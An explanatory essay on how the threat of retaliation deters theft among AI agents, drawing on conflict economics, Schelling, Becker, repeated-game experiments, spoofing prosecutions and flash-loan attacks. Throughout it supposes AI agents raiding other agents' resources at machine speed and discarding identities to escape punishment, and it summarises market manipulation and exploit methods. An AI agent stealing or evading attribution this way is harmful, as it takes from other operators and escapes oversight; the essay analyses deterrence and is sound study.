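# Machine-speed theft, attribution and deterrence by retaliation among AI agents

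## How does the threat of retaliation protect property?

Deterrence by retaliation, also called deterrence by punishment, protects property by threatening anyone who takes it with a later loss. States use it when they promise to answer an attack, and criminal law uses it when it sets fines and prison terms for theft. The idea now also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks for a person or organisation (the operator) and can hold money, buy services and send transactions. An agent can also raid, which here means trying to take resources that another agent holds. It may finish the raid at machine speed, too fast for a person to notice and step in, and under a name that it never uses again. How much of the threat remains under those conditions depends on how it works in ordinary ones, which economists have studied with very simple models.

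### Producing, guarding and raiding

Suppose two agents each have 100 units of resources, which they can spend on producing, guarding what they have, or raiding the other. Economists mostly left raiding out of their models by treating property rights as perfect and free to enforce. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* opens with Vilfredo Pareto's observation that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating what others have produced. Trygve Haavelmo modeled this choice formally in 1954, but according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey *Economics of Conflict* (2006), hardly anyone followed him until Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later.

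The models need a rule that turns fighting effort into results. Economists call it a contest success function, and in its simplest form the share an agent wins is its own fighting effort divided by the total:

p₁ = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two agents' fighting efforts, and p₁ can be either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it (Hirshleifer, 1989, *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*). A more general version raises each F to a power m, which measures how decisive fighting is. The higher m is, the more a small lead in effort raises p₁.

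Garfinkel and Skaperdas put this rule into a model of guns and butter. Each agent's output is whatever it does not spend on fighting, and the contest divides the two agents' combined output. In equilibrium, two identical agents each spend a fraction m/(m + 1) of their resources on fighting. If m = 1 and each starts with 100, each spends 50 on fighting and gets 50, half of their combined output of 100. With an enforceable truce, each would get 100.

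When both agents put 50 into fighting, each wins 50, and neither can do better by changing its effort alone. An agent that cuts its effort to 40 enlarges the pot to 110 but wins only four ninths of it, about 48.9. An agent that raises its effort to 60 wins six elevenths of a pot of 90, about 49.1. Total disarmament is not an equilibrium either, because if neither agent armed, either could seize the whole pot with the smallest effort.

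Insecure property also changes how wealth is distributed. Suppose one agent starts with 120 units and the other with 80. In this model both still spend 50 on fighting and end with 50, so the richer agent loses its advantage. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it has less to lose by neglecting production. If both agents have 100 units but one is four times as productive as the other, the less productive agent spends twice as much on fighting and wins two thirds of the output. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that power is inversely related to the value of an agent's resources at their marginal productivity. The equal outcome in the first example is the less robust result, since Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it need not hold when the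 two agents' inputs complement each other in production.

The pessimistic conclusion about disarmament depends on the contest function. Hirshleifer showed that peace can be stable when success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, because a tiny effort no longer wins everything. In his numerical example, two agents contest a prize of 100, neither spends anything on fighting, and each keeps 50. He thought the ratio form suited clashes on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest function when they wrote. Skaperdas also found that a single encounter need not end in conflict, although one agent may dominate the other when they cooperate. Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that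 an order without government can last only if additional fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

In the guns-and-butter model, fighting effort covers both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated the two into offensive weapons and fortifications. They studied whether a "nonaggressive equilibrium" is possible, in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and property is fully secure.

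A small calculation shows how guarding could bring that about. An agent holds 100 units and chooses how many to spend on guarding. A raider sees this level of guarding and decides how much effort to spend on raiding, giving up one unit of its own production for each unit of effort. If guarding and raiding are equally effective, the holder does best to spend 25 on guarding, and the raider then also spends 25 and takes half. If guarding is five times as effective as raiding, and the holder spends 20 on it, even the first unit of raiding effort gains the raider no more than the production it gives up. The raider therefore does not raid, and the holder keeps everything except the 20. Property is safe in this case because guarding is much more effective than raiding and the raider can see the guarding before it decides.

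These one-shot models don't include retaliation. Each agent arms, the contest divides the goods, and the game ends, so an agent that loses its property has no later move in which to punish the winner. Force matters only because it affects who gets the goods.

Punishment becomes possible once the agents meet again or the victim can strike back. Suppose the two agents from the earlier example, with 100 units each, disarm on the understanding that a single raid will return them to the armed equilibrium for good. Each earns 100 a round while peace lasts. A raider can take nearly all 200 units once, which is nearly 100 more than it would earn in peace, but it then earns 50 a round instead of 100. If d is the chance after every round that there will be another, the expected future loss is 50 × d/(1 − d), which outweighs the gain when d is at least two thirds. When d is lower, the agents are too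 unlikely to meet again for the threat to deter a raid.

A longer future can also encourage fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that fighting can shift the balance of strength far into the future, which a series of short-term settlements cannot do. An agent that cares a lot about later rounds may therefore fight now to face a weaker rival afterwards. The repeated-game argument assumes that the victim of a raid can still punish the raider.

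### Punishment, denial and credibility

Guarding property and retaliating against raiders both discourage raids, but strategists distinguish between them. *Deterrence and Defense*, by the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961), brought the two into one framework, and they are now usually called deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes a raid unlikely to succeed or be profitable, for example through a vault or a limit on how much an account can send in a day. Punishment leaves the goods within reach but threatens the raider with a loss for taking them.

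To punish a thief, the defender must know who it is, whereas a vault also stops thieves who are never identified. Guarding property uses resources every day, whether or not a thief comes, while retaliation uses them only when the threat has failed to deter. A threat that everyone believes therefore protects property using very few resources.

The threat of retaliation deters a thief only if the thief believes it, and making it believable is difficult because retaliating after a theft may add to the victim's losses without recovering anything. If striking back costs 30 and recovers nothing, a victim that considers only its own balance will not retaliate, and a thief that foresees this can ignore the threat.

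Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, worked through this problem for nuclear strategy. He observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen did doubt that they would defend France. The threat to defend California is credible without any effort, but a country has to make a threat credible if it might prefer not to carry it out when the time comes.

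Schelling's main way to make a threat credible was to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy must plan for a fight. Xenophon put his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine for the same reason. The defender commits itself to reacting and leaves the attacker the last clear chance to avoid a conflict. An automatic response goes further. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks into Berlin. Schelling granted that such displays can impress people, but he doubted that the United States should rest its own credibility on them.

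Schelling also saw that a bigger threat can be less believable. A tank facing a crowd may deter nobody, because people doubt that the crew will crush them over a minor trespass. A mildly electrified bumper is more believable because it does less harm and works without anyone having to decide to use it. No threat can work on someone who does not hear it, does not understand it or cannot control the behaviour in question. Schelling compared the attempt to warn Iran's prime minister Mossadegh, in the early 1950s, to telling a new puppy that it will get a beating if it wets the floor.

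### When a threat is large enough

The economics of crime addresses how large the loss must be to deter an offender. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. If the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected loss is p × f. Becker wrote that a society that cared only about deterrence could push p close to 1 and set f above the gain from the offence. But catching people is expensive, and a lower p with a proportionately higher f deters a risk-neutral offender just as well.

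Becker had courts and police in mind. Where the victim does its own enforcing, it helps to split his single probability into three. The threat deters a raid worth G when

G ≤ (chance of detection) × (chance of correct attribution) × (chance that the victim retaliates) × (loss imposed)

Suppose a raid is worth 100 to the raider. The victim has a 0.8 chance of noticing the raid, a 0.5 chance of naming the right culprit if it notices, and a 0.9 chance of retaliating if it names the right culprit. It therefore punishes the raider 36 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). To deter the raid, retaliation must inflict a loss of at least 100/0.36, or about 278, compared with 100 if punishment were certain.

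| Detection | Correct attribution | Retaliation | Share of raids punished | Loss needed to deter a raid worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.2% | 1,389 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% | 2,222 |

Because the chances multiply, a single low one makes punishment unlikely overall, and if any of them is zero, no penalty is large enough. A heavier penalty can make up for a low chance only up to a limit, because nobody can lose more than they have at stake, meaning whatever money, reputation or future trade punishment could take from them. A raider with 200 at stake, facing the 36 per cent chance, expects to lose 72 at most and comes out ahead on a raid worth 100. As with Schelling's tank, raising the threatened loss from 278 to 2,222 may make retaliation less likely, which raises the required loss again. Heavy penalties also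 do more damage when they fall on the innocent.

Attitudes to risk can shift the threshold. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction affects crime more than a change in the punishment. In his framework, that pattern implies that offenders like risk. A small chance of a large loss would deter such offenders less than the formula suggests, and would deter offenders who dislike risk more.

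Denial lowers the left-hand side of the same condition, the raider's expected gain. If guarding cuts the raid's chance of success to one half, the expected gain falls from 100 to 50, and the loss needed to deter the raider at a 36 per cent chance of punishment falls from 278 to about 139. A holder can therefore make up for weak punishment with better guarding, and whether guarding or punishment takes fewer resources will depend on the setting.

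AI agents may change several terms of the condition at once. Speed affects detection because a raid can be over before the victim knows of it. Identity affects the loss because an agent that discards its name may leave nothing of value to punish. Attribution gets harder when the trail ends at an account or a session without revealing the operator. The remaining term, the response to threats, depends on whether the victim's agent will actually retaliate and whether the raiding agent considers a threatened loss when it decides what to do.

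## What changes when a theft ends before it is detected?

An agent can empty an account in milliseconds, while the owner may not check the balance until the next morning. The detection lag, the time from the start of a raid until the victim knows of it, is then far longer than the raid. The victim cannot interrupt the raid and may be unable to recover what it lost, but it still has a chance to punish the thief unless the thief has disappeared.

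Interrupting a raid and recovering the goods both reduce what the raider expects to keep, so they work as denial. Suppose a raider tries to take 100 units from a victim that can detect raids in progress. If the victim stops half of all attempts and later recovers 40 per cent of what the successful ones take, the raider's expected gain is 30. If the raid is too fast to stop and the transfer is irreversible, the expected gain rises to 100. At the 36 per cent chance of punishment in the earlier example, the loss needed to deter the raid rises from about 83 to 278. The victim can still threaten punishment, but the threatened loss must be more than three times as large. A tax authority, for example, may discover evasion years after the false return, too late to interrupt it, and still fine the taxpayer, who has usually stayed put and kept earning.

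### How a late penalty loses its force

In a simple model, a raider gains a lump sum G from a raid. It also earns v a day from a relationship that the victim can end, such as regular trade or access to a market. With probability q, the victim catches and identifies the raider and ends the relationship T days after the raid. T includes the time the victim needs to detect the raid, work out who did it and act.

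Two things reduce the weight of a future loss. The raider discounts later income at a rate of r a day, so a unit of income t days ahead is worth e^(−rt) units now. Agents also disappear at a rate of h a day, because operators shut them down, tasks end, or an agent drops its name for a new one. The chance that an agent is still active after t days is e^(−ht), and its average remaining life is 1/h days. An agent that has gone earns nothing from the relationship and so loses nothing when the victim ends it. At the time of the raid, the income at risk on day t is therefore worth v × e^(−(r+h)t). Over all days from T onwards this adds up to e^(−(r+h)T) × v/(r+h), and the threat deters the raid when

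G ≤ q × e^(−(r+h)T) × v/(r+h)

Suppose v is 10 a day, r is 0.001 a day, T is seven days and q is 0.5. If agents never disappear, the threat of retaliation deters thefts of up to about 4,965. If h is 1 a day, so that an agent lasts one day on average, the threat deters thefts of up to only about 0.005. The table gives the largest deterred theft for other lifetimes and delays, with the same v, r and q.

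| Average life of the agent | Punishment at once | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (h = 0) | 5,000 | 4,965 | 4,852 |
| 100 days (h = 0.01) | 455 | 421 | 327 |
| 10 days (h = 0.1) | 50 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 1 day (h = 1) | 5 | 0.005 | almost 0 |

For the agent that never disappears, delaying punishment by a week weakens the deterrent by less than 1 per cent. The agent with an average life of one day has less than one chance in a thousand of still existing after a week. Punishing it immediately would raise the largest deterred theft about a thousandfold, but only to 5, because such an agent has little future income to lose.

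A victim can also use the delay to identify the thief. Suppose a victim that acts after one day has a 0.2 chance of catching and identifying the thief, and one that investigates for seven days has a 0.5 chance. The longer investigation raises the largest deterred theft from about 2,000 to 4,965 against an agent that never disappears, but lowers it from about 0.7 to 0.005 against the one-day agent. With these numbers, the longer investigation deters larger thefts only if agents last longer than about six and a half days on average.

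The analysis so far assumes that agents disappear for reasons unrelated to theft. A thief can also flee on purpose, but it then gives up the relationship, so it loses little only if the relationship was worth little to it or it can come back under another name. If the income v belongs to an operator that stays in business for years, h is the rate at which operators disappear. An agent that runs for a minute can then still expose its operator to a large loss if the victim can connect the two.

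### Fast replies to visible moves

Agents that deal with each other all day can also respond to each other's moves within seconds. Fast responses should discourage cheating, because the cheat enjoys its gain for less time. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) begins with a computer system that airlines adopted in the early 1990s, which let them change fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier to keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion.

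Two property holders face the same incentive problem as the airlines, although the airlines cooperated at their customers' expense. Each side gains by undercutting or raiding the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither does. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. If both players know when their dealings will end, the standard argument is that they will never cooperate. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because no later round remains in which to punish. Both foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

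The argument depends on reasoning back from the last round to the one before it. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, modelled continuous time as a series of rounds on an infinitely fine grid, where no moment comes immediately before the end, so that step is impossible. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, they found that once the players discard inferior strategies, the only outcome left is that both cooperate the whole time. But Bergin and MacLeod's 1993 model of continuous time allowed almost any pattern of behaviour, as Friedman and Oprea point out, so the question needed an experiment.

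Friedman and Oprea paired students anonymously for 60-second periods, and the software gave everyone a new partner after each period. Each player earned points at a rate of 10 per period while both cooperated and y while both defected. While only one defected, the defector earned at a rate of x and the cooperator earned nothing. The experimenters set x at 14 or 18 and y at 4 or 8, and cooperation should be hardest when x and y are both high.

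In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw the other's choice almost immediately. In another version, the 60 seconds consisted of eight rounds, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each round. In the one-shot version, they learned it only at the end of the period. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after the first 12 periods, when behaviour had settled.

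| Reward for defecting alone (x) | Payoff if both defect (y) | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In further sessions, the number of rounds ranged from 2 to 60. Cooperation never developed with two or four rounds, but with 60 it came close to its level in continuous play.

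Players in the continuous version responded to a defection after a median of 0.62 seconds, about 1 per cent of the period. With x at 18 and y at 4, a player who defects halfway through gains only 0.08 points before the other player responds. If both then defect until the end, the first defector loses about 2.9 points. In practice the punishment was usually much shorter. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85 per cent of the time.

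Some players tried something close to a machine-speed raid by defecting for an instant and switching back before the other player could react. Friedman and Oprea call this blitzing. In one example, a player earned a fraction of a penny this way, repeated it many times over the next 15 seconds, and stopped when the other player defected in return.

The median cooperation rate stayed at 100 per cent until the last few seconds, then fell to zero in all but the easiest version of the game. By then the players had almost nothing left to lose, much like an agent about to disappear.

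Why it did not break down earlier is less obvious, since each player would like to defect just before the other. Friedman and Oprea adapted an idea that Roy Radner published in 1986, which is that players may not bother to correct a plan that is only slightly worse than the best one. With the same payoffs, a player who never defects first loses at most 0.12 points compared with perfect timing, while a player who defects half a period too early loses about 2.9. Waiting is therefore almost always a good plan. From this they derived a prediction for the median rate of cooperation:

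1 − √2 × x × τ/(10 − y)

Here τ is the reply time as a share of the period. For x = 18 and y = 4, the formula gives 96 per cent in continuous time, and the researchers observed 89 per cent. With eight rounds it gives 47 per cent, and they observed 50 per cent. The formula rests on strong simplifying assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge, and other near-equilibria of the same game lead to different predictions.

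Fast replies worked in this experiment because points accrued second by second, so a faster reply meant a smaller gain from defecting. A fast reply can't reduce the gain from a theft that moves everything at once. Suppose a single keystroke had transferred 8 points to the player who pressed it. With y at 4, that player would have lost at most 6 points from an instant reply followed by mutual defection for the whole period, and so would still have come out at least 2 points ahead.

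### Fast replies to noisy information

Friedman and Oprea's players also knew exactly what their partners were doing. When players have to infer it from imperfect information, acting quickly can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes between lowering the interest rate, letting players change their actions more often, and getting information to them sooner. These changes have different effects when information is imperfect, but the same effect when it is perfect, because each then makes the future count for more relative to the gain from cheating now.

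In their model, players see occasional signals about whether the others are cooperating. If the signals are bad news, such as an alarm that goes off more often when someone cheats, players can punish when one arrives, and they can sustain some cooperation even when they act very often. If the signals are good news, such as confirmations that all is well, the only evidence of cheating is a missing signal. In a very short interval there is usually no confirmation whether or not anyone has cheated, so a missing one is almost no evidence and cooperation becomes impossible.

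*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) reaches a harsher result for two firms that try to keep prices high by limiting their output. Neither firm sees the other's output, but both see a market price that depends on total output and random shocks, so a low price may mean that the other firm has cheated or that demand was weak. The firms cannot sustain any collusion if the price moves gradually, without sudden informative events, and they can respond to it quickly.

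When firms can change their output more often, their tests for cheating produce more false alarms. A firm gains less by cheating in a shorter interval, but the price in that interval is also weaker evidence of cheating. According to *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010), a test strict enough to deter cheating has a false-alarm probability roughly proportional to the square root of the interval's length. If the interval becomes 100 times shorter, each test is about a tenth as likely to give a false alarm, but the firms run 100 times as many tests, so they get about ten times as many false alarms. Each false alarm starts a price war that wipes out some of the profit from cooperating.

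Waiting to judge a month of prices together works only if something prevents the firms from acting during the month or gives them better information. Otherwise, a firm that sees high prices in the first two weeks knows that the monthly average will probably pass, so it can safely cheat in the last two.

The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, had this problem. Its members first agreed on a target price, and when prices fell short of it, the European executives blamed the American company ADM. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the other members could not prove it from the price. The members then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that the new arrangement replaced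 a continuous, noisy signal about the whole group with a slower one about each member.

It also replaced a price war with a payment. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's 2010 paper shows that this difference matters in general when two players act very often. A price war, or a round of mutual raiding, destroys value on both sides. Gradual, noisy information cannot support that kind of punishment, because false alarms would destroy too much value. It can support compensation, which moves value from one player to the other, but only if the evidence helps to tell the two players apart. Sudden informative events, such as an accident or a large client's purchase, can support both compensation and mutually destructive punishment.

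In the 2007 model, intermediate response speeds are best. Very slow responses are a problem because a firm that can't change its output for a long time leaves the other free to cheat for that long. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) uses a small game to show the problems with both very fast and very slow responses. Two firms each produce three or four units per period. If both produce three, each expects a profit of 2 per period. A firm that produces four while the other produces three expects 4, and if both produce four, each expects zero. The expected price is 12 minus total output, and random shocks move the actual price by 1.3 in a typical period. Players can change their output every period, every two periods or every three.

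Suppose the firms cooperate until the average price since their last decision falls below 5, and then each produce four units permanently. The expected price is 6 if both cooperate and 5 if one cheats. In the table, the expected loss from cheating is the increase in the chance that cooperation ends, multiplied by the value of future cooperation.

| Periods between decisions | Chance of a false alarm within six periods | Expected loss from cheating, compared with the gain |
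|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 86% |
| 2 | 36% | 101% |
| 3 | 17% | 93% |

Cheating is profitable when players can act every period, because frequent false alarms leave little future cooperation to lose. It is also profitable when they can act only every three periods, because the cheat gains for three periods before anyone can respond. Bigoni and colleagues calculated that cheating can be deterred only at the middle speed, and only with a cutoff price in the narrow range from about 4.76 to 5.06.

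People followed the theory only in part. *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) reports that in the full experiment, at Tilburg University, players cooperated 28 per cent of the time when they could act every period, 24 per cent at the middle speed and 23 per cent at the slowest. The differences were not statistically significant. When players could chat before the game, cooperation rose at every speed and was significantly more common at the middle one. The chance to talk mattered much more than the speed of response. Even when cooperation is possible in theory, players who cannot talk may fail to coordinate on it.

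The experiments and the theory are compatible because the players in each had different information. In Friedman and Oprea's experiments, players saw every defection and knew who was responsible, so they could reply both quickly and accurately. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model saw only a noisy total, and replying quickly led them to punish too often on too little evidence.

Thefts among agents could resemble either case. A raid that empties an account is sudden, and once the victim notices it, there is little doubt that something happened. False alarms should be a smaller problem than finding the thief and making it lose more than the lump sum it gained. A raider that skims a tiny amount from each of many trades leaves evidence more like the lysine price, in which theft and bad luck look alike. A victim that retaliates at machine speed against every bad trade would mostly punish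 agents that had stolen nothing.

### When a longer future encourages raiding

In the lag-and-exit condition, if a theft brings a one-off gain, a longer life makes an agent easier to deter because it has more to lose. But if the stolen goods keep producing income, a longer life also makes the theft more valuable.

In the model of conflict in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), agents waste more of their resources the more they value the future. The waste also grows with their initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is.

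A long future can make a raid worthwhile. In a variation on the earlier example, a raid costs 100 and captures computing capacity that earns the raider 6 a day for as long as the raider exists. The victim has a 0.5 chance of catching and identifying the raider, in which case it can still end a relationship worth 10 a day to the raider after seven days, but it cannot take the capacity back. An agent that lasts one day on average expects to earn only about 6 from the raid, so it does not raid. An agent that never disappears values the same capacity at 6,000, which leaves it 935 ahead after subtracting the cost of 100 and an expected punishment of 4,965.

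If the capacity earned only 4 a day, the long-lived agent would lose by raiding. It would also lose if the victim could always take the capacity back after a week, because the raider would then have earned only about 42 from a raid that cost 100.

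## What have fast theft and manipulation in automated markets shown?

Trading programs have taken money from one another at machine speed for well over a decade. On a regulated stock or futures exchange, every order passes through a broker that knows its customer's legal name. On a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, people trade from addresses, which anyone can create in a moment and abandon after use. Both keep detailed records, but an exchange's records usually lead to a person or company that a court can reach, while a blockchain's may lead only to an address.

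### Spoofing and the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 1,000 points and regained most of them within about half an hour. Almost five months later, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that traced this Flash Crash to a mutual fund company's selling program. The program was set to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. Prices recovered after a five-second trading halt. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices, which most blockchains have no way to do.

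The joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Sarao's program placed large orders to sell E-mini contracts and kept them far enough from the current price that they would rarely go through. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao profited from the price movement. On the day of the crash, his program kept up to $200 million of such orders in the market for more than two hours. He switched it off minutes before the market hit its lowest point.

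How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC's head of enforcement held him significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, reconstructed the entire order book millisecond by millisecond and found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. In their view, the data fit the regulators' original explanation, a very large sale into a nervous market.

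Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The CFTC settlement required him to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount. In 2020, after he had helped prosecutors and spent four months in a British jail, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. If he had cared only about money, the prospect of losing three times his gains would have deterred him as long as he thought the chance of punishment was above one third. This assumes he could pay, but according to Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020), he had lost most of his fortune in bad investments, some of them frauds.

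The five-year delay did little to protect him, because he kept trading in the same market under his own name. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a penalty five years away weighs only about a fifth less than an immediate one. The delay arose because the authorities took years to recognise what his orders meant. Identifying him was not difficult, since the exchange had already questioned him about those orders.

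Michael Coscia, an American trader, operated much faster. In 2011 he used a program that placed and cancelled large orders within fractions of a second, and he made about $1.4 million in ten weeks. British and American regulators penalised him in July 2013, less than two years later. In 2015 a jury convicted him in the first criminal trial for spoofing, and he received a three-year prison sentence. No person could have stepped in during one of his trades, but he repeated the pattern thousands of times through accounts in his company's name, and each repetition added to the evidence against him.

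Prosecutors also had the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed two months after the Flash Crash and which expressly banned spoofing.

### Races that nobody punishes

A trader can also take money from others by being faster, without breaking any rule. Market makers are firms that post prices at which they will buy and sell. When news changes what a share is worth, a posted price is briefly out of date. The market maker tries to cancel it before faster firms can trade at it. If one of those firms trades first, it gains what the market maker loses.

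Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these contests in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so the researchers used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered about 2.2 billion messages over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two firms tried to trade or cancel at the same price in the same share, too close together in time for one to be reacting to the other, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

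A typical large British share had about one race a minute, and the most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). Together, the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000, because market makers set less favourable prices to cover their losses. The researchers estimated that eliminating the races, for example by collecting orders into frequent auctions, would lower the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They also estimated that races in share markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year, although they extrapolated that figure from nine weeks on one exchange.

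The exchange knows within moments which firm won. The chances of detection and correct attribution in the condition for deterrence are both close to 1, but the chance of retaliation is zero because the winner has done nothing illegal. Market makers can only guard against losses, by charging more or buying faster equipment.

Spending on speed resembles the fighting effort in the guns-and-butter model. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data from 16 to 13 milliseconds. They also found that brief price gaps between E-mini futures and a fund that holds the same shares lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had to be much faster to capture a gap, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

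### Linking orders to people

The Flash Crash showed how long regulators took to assemble records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database records each order's origin and every later change, cancellation and trade. A code links the orders that one customer places through different brokers, so a regulator can see one trader's activity across the whole market without asking each broker for its files.

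The SEC has since reduced the personal information in the database. In February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, after years of complaints that a hacker could steal them all at once. The customer codes remain, and regulators can ask the broker for the name behind a code. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the database, which cost roughly $250 million a year. The SEC relaxed some processing requirements that autumn to save money. At the start of 2026 the database was still running but under a broad review.

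Since January 2018, the European Union has required trading firms' records and reports to include a code for the person or algorithm that made each investment decision, and another for the one that carried it out. The firm chooses the codes but must use them consistently, so an investigator can follow one program through thousands of orders and ask the firm who was in charge of it. The codes were still required at the start of 2026, though the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, began looking for ways to simplify the reporting rules in 2025.

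Both systems mainly shorten the search for a culprit, and neither would have changed the Sarao case much. He traded futures, which the Consolidated Audit Trail leaves out, and the exchange already knew his name. Investigators still have to distinguish orders a trader meant to cancel from the start from those the trader placed honestly and later decided to cancel. Better records can help with that too, because a pattern across thousands of orders is stronger evidence of intent than any one cancellation.

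### Theft within a single transaction

Many blockchains run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Some of these contracts offer flash loans, which a borrower must take out and repay within the same transaction. The lender doesn't need collateral or the borrower's identity, because if the borrower fails to repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

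A thief who finds a flaw in a contract can therefore borrow millions, use them to exploit the flaw, repay the loan and keep the difference, all in one transaction. Nobody can interrupt it, because the ledger never records a halfway state. The thief needs hardly any money and loses only the transaction fee if the attempt fails, so even a small chance of success can make it worthwhile. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin et al., 2021) examined two early attacks of this kind and calculated returns of more than 500,000 per cent on the attackers' own outlay.

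On 13 March 2023, flash-loan attacks took about $197 million from the London lending service Euler Finance within minutes. Its developers could not reverse the transfers, but they could send the attacker messages attached to blockchain transactions. They offered to let the attacker keep 10 per cent in exchange for returning the rest. When that failed, they promised $1 million for information leading to an arrest. Over the next three weeks the attacker sent back nearly everything, along with an apology signed "Jacob". Euler later valued the recovered funds at about $240 million, more than it had lost, because the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, had risen.

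It is unclear why the attacker gave in. The attacker expressed remorse in the apology, but also had good reason to fear arrest. Anyone could track the stolen money on the public ledger, and every attempt to spend it risked linking the address to a person. The theft took minutes, but spending $197 million safely takes much longer, so Euler still had something to offer. The outcome suggests that a threat combined with a way out can work, at least against a person with an ordinary life to lose, but it doesn't show how often.

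### The trading-bot case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a software bug on Ethereum, at the expense of trading bots. The bots watched for other people's pending trades and bought just ahead of them, to sell at a higher price moments later. Such profits from the order of transactions are called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, reports that the bots apparently traded for three entities, and that only one person came forward as an alleged victim.

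The brothers spent months planning the 12-second theft, according to prosecutors. The indictment accused them of secretly manipulating the order of transactions, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. US authorities arrested them on 15 May 2024, a little over 13 months after the event. By then, prosecutors alleged, the brothers had moved $20 million into dollar accounts through a chain of addresses and foreign exchanges. Foreign authorities froze another $3 million, according to Digital Money Box's *MIT Brothers Who Exploited MEV Bots for $25M Must Face Trial*.

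The Ethereum network had automatically penalized the act long before that. Anyone who validates blocks of transactions, by checking them and adding them to the ledger, must post a deposit of 32 ether, and the network takes part of it for certain kinds of misconduct. The validator the brothers used lost about one ether, then worth roughly $1,800, almost at once. The penalty needed no investigation, but it was less than a ten-thousandth of what the brothers had gained.

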